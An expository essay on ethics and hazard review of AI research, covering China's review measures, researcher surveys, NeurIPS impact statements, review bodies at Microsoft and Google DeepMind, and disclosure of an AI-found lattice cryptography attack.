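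The experts could deal with part of this under the existing rules, which let them tie a check to a particular step. The training slides give the example of reviewing the justification for using primates before those experiments start. For an AI project, the experts could require a check shortly before the team releases its model, when there is something to test. The two screeners would still have to guess from the proposal, perhaps years earlier, which models would need a check.

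## China's legal requirement for ethics review of AI research

Since December 1, 2023, Chinese universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have had to conduct ethics reviews of research that may pose ethical risks, including AI research with no human participants. The requirement applies regardless of who funds the work, whereas a Horizon Europe grant condition binds only researchers who accept the grant. This makes China the main exception to the general lack of review of academic AI research. But researchers make the first judgment about whether their project poses a risk, and there is little evidence on how committees treat AI projects.

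### The 2023 measures

Ten bodies issued the rules in September 2023, including the ministries of science, education and industry and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated them into English as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The word "trial" means the measures are provisional, but they are in force.

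The Chinese measures require review of research that involves human participants, personal information or laboratory animals, and of any other research that may pose ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Under the American Common Rule, by contrast, danger to outsiders never triggers board review. The Chinese measures also have no exemption for publicly available personal information, so the 2017 face-photograph study would probably have needed review for its training data alone.

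An institution must set up an ethics review committee if it works in fields such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not define "sensitive," so a computer science faculty could argue that it doesn't need a committee. Other institutions may set one up if they have projects to review. An institution without a suitable committee must commission another committee in writing, so it may need to have its research reviewed even if it doesn't need its own committee.

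A committee needs at least seven members, two more than an American IRB requires. They must include scientists in the relevant field, specialists in areas such as ethics and law, people of different genders and people from other institutions. The rules do not require anyone to represent the public or the groups that a technology might affect.

The project leader first assesses the project's risks, using a method the committee has written. If the assessment finds the project in scope, the leader applies for review and describes the plan, the possible risks, the precautions against them and how the team will announce its results. For work with data and algorithms, the committee checks that the system's design and application are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable, and that the team protects users. It also weighs the project's risks against its benefits. The measures have no equivalent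 of the long-range effects clause, so a committee may count harm to people who never took part in the study.

Most projects get an ordinary review at a meeting. Low-risk projects can go through a simplified review. Projects on a national list need a second review by outside experts.

| | Ordinary review | Simplified review | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | By default | Minimal risk, a minor change to an approved plan, or a follow-up without major changes | Projects on the national list, after the committee has passed them |
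| Who decides | At least five members at a meeting, by a two-thirds majority | At least two members chosen by the chair | At least five experts convened by a province or ministry, by a two-thirds majority |
| Time limit | Usually 30 days | No separate limit | Usually 30 days |
| Follow-up | Usually at least once a year | The committee can adjust the frequency | Usually at least every six months |

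Minimal risk means much the same as in the American rule. Reviewers in the simplified procedure cannot reject a project themselves. If any of them gives a negative opinion, raises a doubt or disagrees with another reviewer, the project goes to a full meeting.

Unlike the faculty committee in Zurich, a Chinese committee can refuse a project and suspend or end one it has already approved. Researchers must report changes that may affect the risks.

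Institutions must register each new committee, along with its members, charter and working rules, on a national platform within 30 days. They must also individually register each approved project that is on the national list, but not ordinary projects. By March 31 each year, they must report on the committee's work and on the listed projects.

Starting research without approval, exceeding what the committee approved, and obtaining approval by fraud are violations. The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws. The institution is mainly responsible for investigating its researchers, but a higher authority investigates if the institution or its leaders are under suspicion.

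### The list for expert review

The list in the 2023 measures has seven entries:

1. Creating new species that could have a major effect on human life and health, values or the environment.
2. Putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and letting them develop in an animal's womb.
3. Basic research that alters the genetic material of human reproductive cells, fertilized eggs or early embryos.
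4. Clinical studies of brain implants that connect to computers, for treating neurological and mental illness.
5. Developing systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health.
6. Developing algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilize public opinion or guide social awareness.
7. Developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with safety or health risks.

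The entry on public opinion resembles some of China's internet rules. According to an April 2026 overview by the law firm Han Kun, companies whose recommendation algorithms have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must register them with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. Recommendation algorithms include those that choose a user's news feed, short videos or search results. A similar duty has applied since January 2023 to services that generate text, voices or images.

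Those rules apply to online services, while the ethics list covers research and development, so a university prototype could need expert review before it has any users. The language model that the Zurich team used to write persuasive comments on Reddit would plausibly need such review. But the entry gives no threshold, such as audience size, and it is unclear whether it would cover a small laboratory experiment on persuasion or a program that only measures public opinion.

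The entry on autonomous systems covers systems that make decisions with little human involvement in situations where a mistake could endanger people. Self-driving cars and programs that adjust a patient's medication without a doctor would fit. A program that recommends a dose to a doctor probably would not, because the doctor decides. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so an AI agent that attacks computer systems by itself might fall under this entry.

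The list omits some of the most worrying dual-use work. For example, the toxicity-prediction tool that troubled Stanford's panel neither influences public opinion nor makes autonomous decisions. In China, the university's own committee would review it, and might not know how to prevent misuse any better than Stanford's panel did.

### What the AI-specific measures add

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of separate measures for AI. Digital Policy Alert's *China* reports that ten departments jointly adopted the final version on March 20, 2026, and Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the government announced it on April 3. Like the 2023 rules, the AI measures are a trial version, but they took effect the day they were issued rather than almost three months later.

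The final rules kept the draft's main structure. Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET* lists committees, outside service centers, expert review and follow-up every 12 or six months among the 2025 draft's provisions. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of the final text. According to its commentary, every university, institute and company developing AI must now have a committee. The translated article is narrower, because it refers back to the 2023 rule, which includes a condition about sensitive research.

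The service centers are the most practical addition. Provinces and ministries can set them up at existing institutions to review projects for universities or companies whose own committees are missing or inadequate. A center can also carry out expert reviews, but not of projects for which it did the initial review. Researchers with no institution must use a center. That rule would have mattered in Zurich, where the lead researcher left the university before starting the Reddit experiment.

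Applicants must now describe how their algorithm works, where the data come from, how they will test the system, which products they expect to make and who will use them. The committee then considers six subjects:

- human well-being, including the balance of risks and benefits
- fairness, including the choice of training data
- control, meaning whether the system copes with unusual conditions and users can intervene
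- transparency about the system's purpose, workings and risks
- accountability, for example through logs
- privacy

These criteria are more specific than those of 2023, but they barely cover misuse. Applicants must assess the risks of their technology's "expected application", whereas Horizon Europe applicants are also asked about plausible alternative uses. A team developing image recognition for bird cameras would have no particular reason to mention face recognition on the form, although its committee could still raise it as part of the general review of risks and benefits.

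The separate list for AI has three entries, which are nearly the same as the last three on the 2023 list. A new exception covers services that generate or recommend content or use generative AI. These services may not need expert review if another government procedure already makes ethical compliance a condition for them. This could favor companies, because a firm that registers a public chatbot may avoid expert review, while a university group that builds a similar system purely for research has no registration to rely on.

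### A university project, step by step

Suppose a computer science group at a provincial university wants to build a chatbot that argues with people who spread health rumors on social media, and to test it on real users. The steps the group would follow come from the two sets of measures.

The project leader assesses the risks and finds that the project needs ethics review because it involves human participants and could affect public health and order. The application describes the language model, the posts used to train it, the planned test and the people expected to use the chatbot. It includes consent forms and an emergency plan that covers, for instance, switching off the chatbot if it gives dangerous medical advice.

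The committee decides that the risk is more than minimal and holds a meeting. Members might ask whether the group will tell users that they are talking to a machine, whether the chatbot works equally well for older people, and whether logs will show why it gave a particular answer. Within about 30 days they approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it. A researcher who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee.

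Because the chatbot is meant to change what the public believes, the university also applies to the province for expert review. A university run directly by a ministry or other central body would apply to the ministry responsible, according to a China Electronics News guide to the measures. The province's experts check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and reply within another 30 days. The committee makes the final decision based on their opinion, and the university registers the project on the national platform. If both reviews take the full time allowed, the group waits two months, not counting time for corrections.

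Six months later, the committee looks at the project again. If the group had meanwhile started guessing users' age and political views from their old posts, as the Zurich team did, it would have had to report this. If the risk had changed significantly, both the committee and the experts would have had to review the project again. The procedure depends on the group reporting such changes, since nobody monitors the experiment from day to day.

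Most machine-learning projects would face much less scrutiny. A group trying to speed up image recognition could conclude from its own assessment that the work poses no ethical risk, and so not apply for review. If it did apply, two committee members could probably approve the project under the simplified procedure.

Local rules can be stricter. In December 2024, Chongqing's science and technology bureau issued a review guide that lists the development, supply and use of AI as a separate category of activity that needs review. In April 2026, the Suzhou research institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued an ethics committee charter that requires staff to apply in advance for any teaching or research project that involves AI ethics. The effect of this requirement depends largely on who decides whether a project involves AI ethics.

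### What is known about practice

The best figures come from a survey by Xia, Wang and Ge (2026) in the journal *Chinese Medical Ethics*. They collected answers from 313 institutions between May and July 2024, about six months after the 2023 measures took effect:

| Type of institution | Number surveyed | Had an ethics committee | Committees with fewer than seven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 99 | 86.9% | 10 |
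| Research institutes | 72 | 77.8% | 9 |
| Medical institutions | 53 | 100% | 0 |
| Companies | 89 | 19.1% | 13 |

Most of the universities had an ethics committee, and about one in nine of those committees was below the legal minimum size. Committees were much less common at companies, with 17 among 89 firms.

These numbers are probably better than those for China's universities as a whole. The questionnaire went to institutions that had received national grants for biomedical and health research, where ethics committees are a long-standing requirement. China had 1,365 undergraduate institutions in 2025, and many of them do AI research but have no medical school. The committees' members were also mostly from biomedicine, with too few from ethics, law and sociology. A committee of doctors and biologists may meet the legal minimum but be poorly equipped to judge a recommendation algorithm.

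The people who filled in the survey ran the committees or the offices responsible for ethics, and some answers look generous. For example, 67 companies reported having a way to monitor ethical risks, four times as many as had a committee. In on-site interviews, however, some institutions described a shortage of trained reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures, gaps in following projects after approval and weak accountability for violations.

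The government was still building its AI ethics review system in 2026. In May, the industry ministry started a pilot program in provinces that host national AI innovation zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). At a press conference on August 26, officials said the ministry was organizing review and service trials in several cities, the Beijing News reported.

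Enforcement is the largest gap in what is known about the rules. Neither the ministries nor independent scholars appear to have published how many AI projects the committees have reviewed, changed or refused, how many went to expert review, or whether anyone has been punished for skipping review. Accounts by AI researchers who have been through the procedure are also hard to find.

### Clear responsibility or political control

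Zhou, Sun and Zhou (2024) praise the 2023 measures for naming the responsible institutions, listing the risky activities and introducing expert review. Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, calls the AI measures an important "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing system (Yao, 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*).

The University of Minnesota's IRB did not review the experiment with flawed Linux patches because it found no human subjects. A Chinese university would also have had a duty to consider whether the experiment posed a risk to the life and health of people who depend on Linux. If nobody had considered this, the university would have been at fault as well as the researchers.

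The same breadth gives the state a way to control research it dislikes. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the purpose of review, in its summary of the 2025 draft, as confirming that technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body, approved the 2023 measures, according to the introductory notice on the Shanghai government's website. A staff bulletin at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Physics reprinted the AI measures in the same issue as notices about party discipline and corruption cases.

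Review protects public order, among other interests, and the entry on public opinion can cover very different projects. It would cover a network of fake accounts that spreads medical fraud, and it might cover a tool that helps citizens organize a petition. Government departments choose the experts who judge both kinds of project. The rules also formally apply to the state's own propaganda and surveillance systems, but a panel convened by one department may be reluctant to block a system that another department wants.

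The text of the AI measures gives some support to a more benign reading. None of the six criteria mentions the party, and Geopolitechs finds them broadly in line with Western principles, with more emphasis on control and risk prevention. Authoritarian governments are also not alone in worrying about persuasive AI, as the reaction to the Zurich experiment showed. Only the expert panels' decisions could show how much politics influences the reviews, and the panels don't have to publish them.

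Review can also turn into paperwork without any political motive. Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in November 2026 that the field had consensus but lacked action. She was speaking at the first conference of a new national society for the ethics of science and technology, which Science and Technology Daily covered. She thought the principles were hard to apply because they lacked concrete standards of measurement, and that technology was changing faster than the rules. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University, whose concern is medical research, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理* ("AI and ethics"), that committees differ widely in competence and that researchers must follow an approved plan in substance, not just in form.

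The incentives add to this danger. University committee members judge their colleagues' projects, and the university is the first to investigate any violation, even though the findings could embarrass it. Outside members and expert panels reduce the problem, but the panels review only listed projects that a committee has already approved.

The ministry of science could answer some of these doubts with data it should already have. The annual reports would show how many committees exist and how many listed projects they have handled. If the ministry published those totals and a few anonymized refusals, outsiders could judge whether the committees do more than approve projects.

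## Why university researchers resist review that company researchers accept

Chinese law requires both universities and companies to review risky AI research. In the United States and Europe, some large technology companies review their own research, while most university AI projects have no hazard review. Surveys give little support to the idea that academics object to supervision more than company researchers do. Many university researchers favor review in principle, and some would let reviewers stop a project. Companies can insist on review mainly because they employ the researchers and own the results, though their review arrangements also cause disputes.

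### What researchers say in surveys

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 59% thought that research institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it. The researchers answered in autumn 2019, before chatbots were widely used, so the figure is now mainly of historical interest. Agreeing with the idea also had no consequences for them, whereas a real review could delay their papers.

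No newer survey appears to have repeated the question. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, with answers from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024. About 77% of them worked at universities or research organizations. Asked to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, 10.6% described malicious use and 9.9% misuse. These were the two most common answers, and a hazard review is meant to catch both dangers. But 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey.

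*Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation on the same survey, suggests why researchers who worry about misuse might still be wary of review. Many saw the development of AI as inevitable and were concerned about who sets the research agenda. They preferred to involve the public late in the process, whereas Stanford's panel and the European funders step in at the start.

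Some researchers object even to being asked what harm their work could do. In *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, van Miltenburg (2025) put that question to members of a professional group for researchers who build text-generating programs. One called it "a ridiculous question" and pointed out that matches, hammers and kitchen sinks can also cause harm. Another suggested that ethics boards should assess research proposals. Only 23 of the group's 400 to 500 members replied, so the survey shows the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

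*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports a survey of 50 people about the impact statements that the NeurIPS conference began to require that year. 44% agreed with how the conference framed the requirement, and the share was similar among academics and industry researchers. The two groups also found the statements about equally hard to write. The sample included only about a dozen industry researchers, so this is weak evidence, but academics did not appear more resistant.

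### Whether reviewers should be able to say no

The researchers surveyed in Stanford's first-year evaluation had just been through a hazard review, so they were better placed to judge than most survey respondents. They generally agreed that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, and nobody disagreed more than slightly.

Bernstein and colleagues found more reservations in the interviews. Eleven of the 16 interviewees accepted the panel having the power to reject proposals, but five of those 11 strongly urged it to put discussion first. They wanted it to reject a proposal only after a documented point in the process, and only if the researchers were unwilling to engage with its advice. The panel already worked in a way close to this. Levi called it "more of a collaborative than a compliance model" in the interview published by the Stanford School of Humanities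 and Sciences.

An earth scientist wanted expert reviewers to have the power to decide, because researchers are often not qualified to weigh the harms of their own projects against the benefits. The scientist thought this would protect researchers as well as the public. The interviewees who hesitated to give reviewers this power were mostly engineers. One thought that reviewers should stop a project only if they could show that it was harming people, and should otherwise trust that research leads to good outcomes.

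With so few people interviewed, this difference between disciplines could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters because engineers and computer scientists would write most of the proposals that an AI hazard review examines. All the interviewees had also just received funding and might have felt differently about a panel that had turned them down.

### Academic freedom

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which research will matter. Critics of binding review therefore fear that a committee with power over research topics would block unpopular work along with dangerous work, and that nobody would notice the loss. One Stanford engineer argued that ethical concerns about a project's outcome can make the research more important to do, since the technology is coming anyway. Wang and Kosinski could have defended their face-photograph study the same way, as a warning to gay people that a review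 panel might have blocked.

The views of some IRB staff on gun-control research and the public-opinion entry on China's list suggest that political interference is a real danger.

Bernstein and colleagues answer that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can take a rejected project to another funder. They admit this argument would weaken if such reviews became widespread, since a researcher might then have no other funder to turn to. To limit this risk, they recommend that a panel publish the principles it uses.

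Academic freedom has never exempted professors from the IRB or the biosafety committee. But those bodies mostly control how researchers work, such as whether they obtain consent or use a sealed laboratory. A hazard review may have to consider whether the knowledge itself is dangerous. The academic freedom objection is therefore much stronger against a panel that can forbid a topic than against one that asks researchers to restrict access to a model or delay releasing the code.

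### Scientific merit and social merit

Another Stanford engineer worried that funders would end up judging proposals on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. A mathematically important project with no obvious use could then lose to a mediocre one with a worthy purpose. Applicants would also learn to write whatever the panel liked to read.

However, funders already judge social merit, as the NSF does with its broader impacts criterion. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) point out in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that funders' criteria concentrate on benefits, which gives applicants little reason to mention risks. A team can therefore earn credit for promising to improve policing without being penalized for ignoring the risk of wrongful arrests.

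Horizon Europe avoids a combined score by finishing the scientific evaluation first, as HAI did in the ESR's first year. HAI now lists the panel's recommendation among its selection criteria, so the engineer's worry may be more justified today than in 2021.

### Guessing at distant uses

Much of machine learning is mathematics, and turning a theorem into a product may take years and involve many people. Several respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey thought their work was so far from any application that discussing its effects was speculation. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said they were not qualified to predict effects on society.

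An experiment in another field suggests that they had a point. A British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of their projects. As Prunkl and colleagues recount, very few applicants discussed environmental effects and none discussed future effects on society. Most wrote about relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. Applicants said in interviews that they had lacked guidance and felt out of their depth. Those who considered wider effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

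Stanford's panelists, who came from many departments, often noticed risks that the applicants had missed. This is the best reply to the objection, because it suggests that the difficulty lies partly in asking researchers to identify risks alone. A reviewer doesn't have to predict the future to notice that someone could retrain a bird detector to recognize faces. Van Miltenburg answers the comparison with hammers by arguing that academics are paid to acquire and share knowledge, which obliges them to think about how their work affects society.

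The reply does not cover everything. A researcher who proves how fast a training method converges may have nothing useful to write, and will invent an answer if the form requires one. Nobody appears to have checked how often the harms that reviewers predicted actually happened, either.

### Reviewers who pay nothing for their mistakes

A medical researcher at Stanford doubted that a panel should decide who gets money unless it was also "taking arrows" when a project went wrong. The researcher assumed that an IRB would be in real trouble if it approved many studies that later proved harmful. The ESR, by contrast, does not certify projects, and its panelists face no consequences if one goes wrong.

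Reviewers suffer even less for stopping a harmless or valuable project than for approving a harmful one, because nobody can prove how the stopped project would have turned out. If they expected blame only for approving bad projects, they would have a reason to be too strict, so simply punishing them for errors would not solve the problem.

This argument supports the ESR's design, in which the panel recommends and HAI decides. A panel with binding power would need to give written reasons, hear appeals and publish its mistakes. The public statement that the founders suggested for missed harms would have little consequence for the panelists. But the researchers they review also rarely face consequences when their published methods help a stranger hurt someone.

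### Time, paperwork and the NeurIPS statements

Researchers also complain about the time IRBs take. Prunkl and colleagues cite a large literature that criticizes the boards for bureaucracy and for reaching different decisions on similar studies, although surveys find that researchers generally regard them as useful and necessary. For hazard review, the AI field's main experience of compulsory reflection comes from NeurIPS.

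The 2020 requirement applied to more than 9,000 submissions, and authors had to discuss both positive and negative effects. The statement did not count toward the page limit, and authors of very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the impact adequately, but could not reject a paper because of the statement alone. They could also flag ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. According to Prunkl and colleagues, 13 papers reached the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

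In Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, the vast majority of those who had submitted a paper spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half found it easy. Many still resented it, and one called it another burden on "already overworked researchers." More than three quarters believed their statement had no effect on whether the conference accepted a paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements. One expected authors to start copying from previous years. Some supporters said the requirement forced researchers to reflect.

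Most of the statements were short. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), an analysis of that year's papers, found an average of 169 words, though the longest had more than 4,000. Authors tended to discuss benefits more than harms, although some investigated the ethical problems thoroughly. Lack of help probably explains part of this. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) describes the official guidance as limited, and 92% of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents said examples would have helped.

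Prunkl and colleagues warned that poor statements could make readers feel safer than they should and could turn researchers who found the exercise pointless against responsible research in general. The conference replaced the statements with a checklist after one year, so it is unknown whether authors would have improved with practice.

The current rules require less writing but give the conference more power. The NeurIPS (2026) author handbook requires the checklist but no separate section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. A code of ethics allows NeurIPS to refuse to present a paper, revoke its publication or inform the authors' institutions. The conference does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. The code also says that surveillance should not be used to predict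 characteristics such as race or sexuality, so a study like Wang and Kosinski's could now face objections there.

Compulsory checklist questions may have changed some researchers' habits. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to find conference papers that had collected original data from people. Among these, 53.6% of NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported an independent ethics review, compared with 9.9% of papers from 2021 to 2023 at AAAI, another large AI conference. The NeurIPS checklist could explain part of this difference, but the two conferences may also attract different authors. The figures cover only the treatment of participants, which is easier to report than possible misuse.

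A conference can also act only after the research is finished. Some computer security and networking conferences faced this problem earlier. In 2015 SIGCOMM, a networking conference, accepted a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers without their knowledge. After long debate, the organizers published it with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

### Whether university projects are too small to be dangerous

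Few universities can afford the computing power that the most capable AI models need. Some university researchers therefore argue that universities should leave hazard review to the small number of companies that build such models, and that a professor with a few graphics processors should not have to fill in forms about catastrophic risks.

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, take a similar approach. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its strictest requirements on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Some research universities exceed that revenue, but no university is known to have trained a model with that much computing, so in practice the law does not apply to them.

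New York's legislature went further and explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither state requires anyone to review an ordinary university project.

Size is a reasonable measure of some dangers, such as a general-purpose model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself, but a poor measure of others. Wang and Kosinski needed only photographs and a modest program. The Zurich researchers needed 13 Reddit accounts and a language model they had not built, and the toxicity-prediction tool at Stanford was a university project. Small groups can now also rent access to commercial models that far exceed anything they could train.

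Most small projects are harmless, which is an argument for a quick first screening but not for exempting universities altogether.

### What a company can require

A company hires researchers to work on its behalf, and their contracts usually give it ownership of what they produce. It can therefore require an internal reviewer's approval before anyone submits a paper or releases a model. An employee who disagrees can argue, comply or leave. A professor generally chooses their own topics, owns the copyright in their papers and may have tenure. A university often owns the patents on its researchers' inventions, but it rarely checks a paper before the author posts it online.

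Companies also have more to lose than universities. If a model harms customers, the company may face lawsuits, regulatory action and damage to its brand, and a paper about a flaw in its products could be used against it in court. Some of these reasons for review have little to do with public safety, and a reviewer who protects the company might hold back a paper that the public ought to read. Universities can be penalized too, but it is unusual for a whole institution to be punished for the work of a few people, as the University of Minnesota was when Linux maintainers banned it.

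The law does not explain why company researchers accept review that university researchers resist. In a 2015 talk on the new review system that Microsoft Research had chosen to build, Janice Tsai noted that company laboratories are not subject to the same IRB requirements as universities and may have no ethics review process (Tsai 2015, *Disrupting IRB*).

### Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind

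The Stanford founders admired Microsoft Research's program because it considered effects on communities and societies. The company's current description is narrower and covers roughly what a university already has. *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes a program, dating from 2013, that helps teams planning to work with people or their data protect the human participants in academic research. The program also supports an IRB that has been registered with HHS since 2017.

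Microsoft Research goes somewhat further with *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025), a list of prompts meant to make researchers think about the potential impacts of using a dataset, and to influence how they do the research or describe its limits. Researchers must still get official review from their IRB. So the program that inspired the ESR seems to require less of most machine-learning projects than the ESR does. Microsoft has other bodies, such as its Aether committee, which the ESR's founders thought explored a similar role.

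Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has something closer to a hazard review. As of March 2026, its *Responsibility & Safety* page described a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates the laboratory's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, chaired the council. A separate council under Shane Legg, a co-founder, dealt with extreme risks from future systems. Google DeepMind (2025) said in December that the Responsibility and Safety Council also monitored emerging risks and reviewed ethics and safety assessments.

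The company describes the council's work with teams as "advising and partnering," which sounds more like Stanford's panel than an IRB. The clearest power to say no belongs to DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) says approves model releases. Google can thus stop a finished model even if it only advised the team that built it. Most universities have no equivalent step before a research group puts a model online.

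Google does not appear to publish the council's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it changes or stops a project. Both of its chairs were executives of the laboratory they reviewed. Stanford's panel also had no outside members, but its founders published what the panelists found and what researchers thought of them.

### The dispute over Google's responsibility team

In August 2026 Google's employees were divided over who should oversee this work. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that the company was moving a team of about 90 people who worked on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, which handles lobbying and public policy. The move was part of a reorganization planned for early September. Some staff feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks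 and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they also worried about losing access.

One argument for the move is that a team outside the laboratory does not report to the people whose models it examines. But safety reviewers need to see a model early, and a department that represents the company to governments has reasons to play down bad news. It is unclear whether the reorganization changed the Responsibility and Safety Council.

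The dispute shows how quickly a company can rearrange its oversight. An American university that moved its IRB into the public relations office would risk trouble with federal regulators, whereas Google's review bodies are voluntary. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered both company and university ethics committees insufficient for AI research. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, warns that commercial interests can conflict with researchers' duties to their participants, and notes that companies may ask people who test their language models to sign confidentiality agreements.

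Company researchers may be less content with review than they appear, because their employers can tell those who dislike it to keep quiet, and those who dislike it enough can leave. The researchers who remain may therefore look more willing to accept review than they were when they joined.

### A cryptography result with and without a company

On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. An unreleased version of its Claude model had found the results. The main result is a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and a stronger version of the attack might threaten encryption that governments are now adopting.

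Outside experts assessed the danger almost immediately. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, issued its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* before the end of November, so its members had presumably seen the work before the public did. They concluded that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They expected the attack to improve, but still advised organizations to continue switching to encryption that resists quantum computers. On December 3 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues the standards, said it remained confident in them.

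Suppose a professor and two doctoral students had found the same attack. Neither their IRB nor their biosafety committee would review the work, because it involved no human subjects or organisms. The export control office would probably regard it as fundamental research. A German university might have a committee to advise them, but they would have to approach it themselves and might wait up to three months. Stanford's panel or a Horizon Europe screening would have reviewed only the proposal, before anyone knew the attack existed.

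The group would have to arrange disclosure itself. It could write to NIST, show the proof to a few cryptographers in confidence and agree on a publication date, as good computer security researchers routinely do. NeurIPS tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, but an encryption standard used worldwide has no single owner. The students would also have a strong reason to hurry, because another group, or another company using its own model, could publish first and take the credit.

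Anthropic got this right without a law requiring it to wait for the experts. Its advantage was that it alone controlled the results and could decide when everyone involved would publish. A university could offer researchers some of the same help by keeping a list of outside specialists who have agreed to read dangerous results at short notice, and by having one office contact them. Researchers would still decide whether to publish, which would avoid most of the objections about academic freedom.
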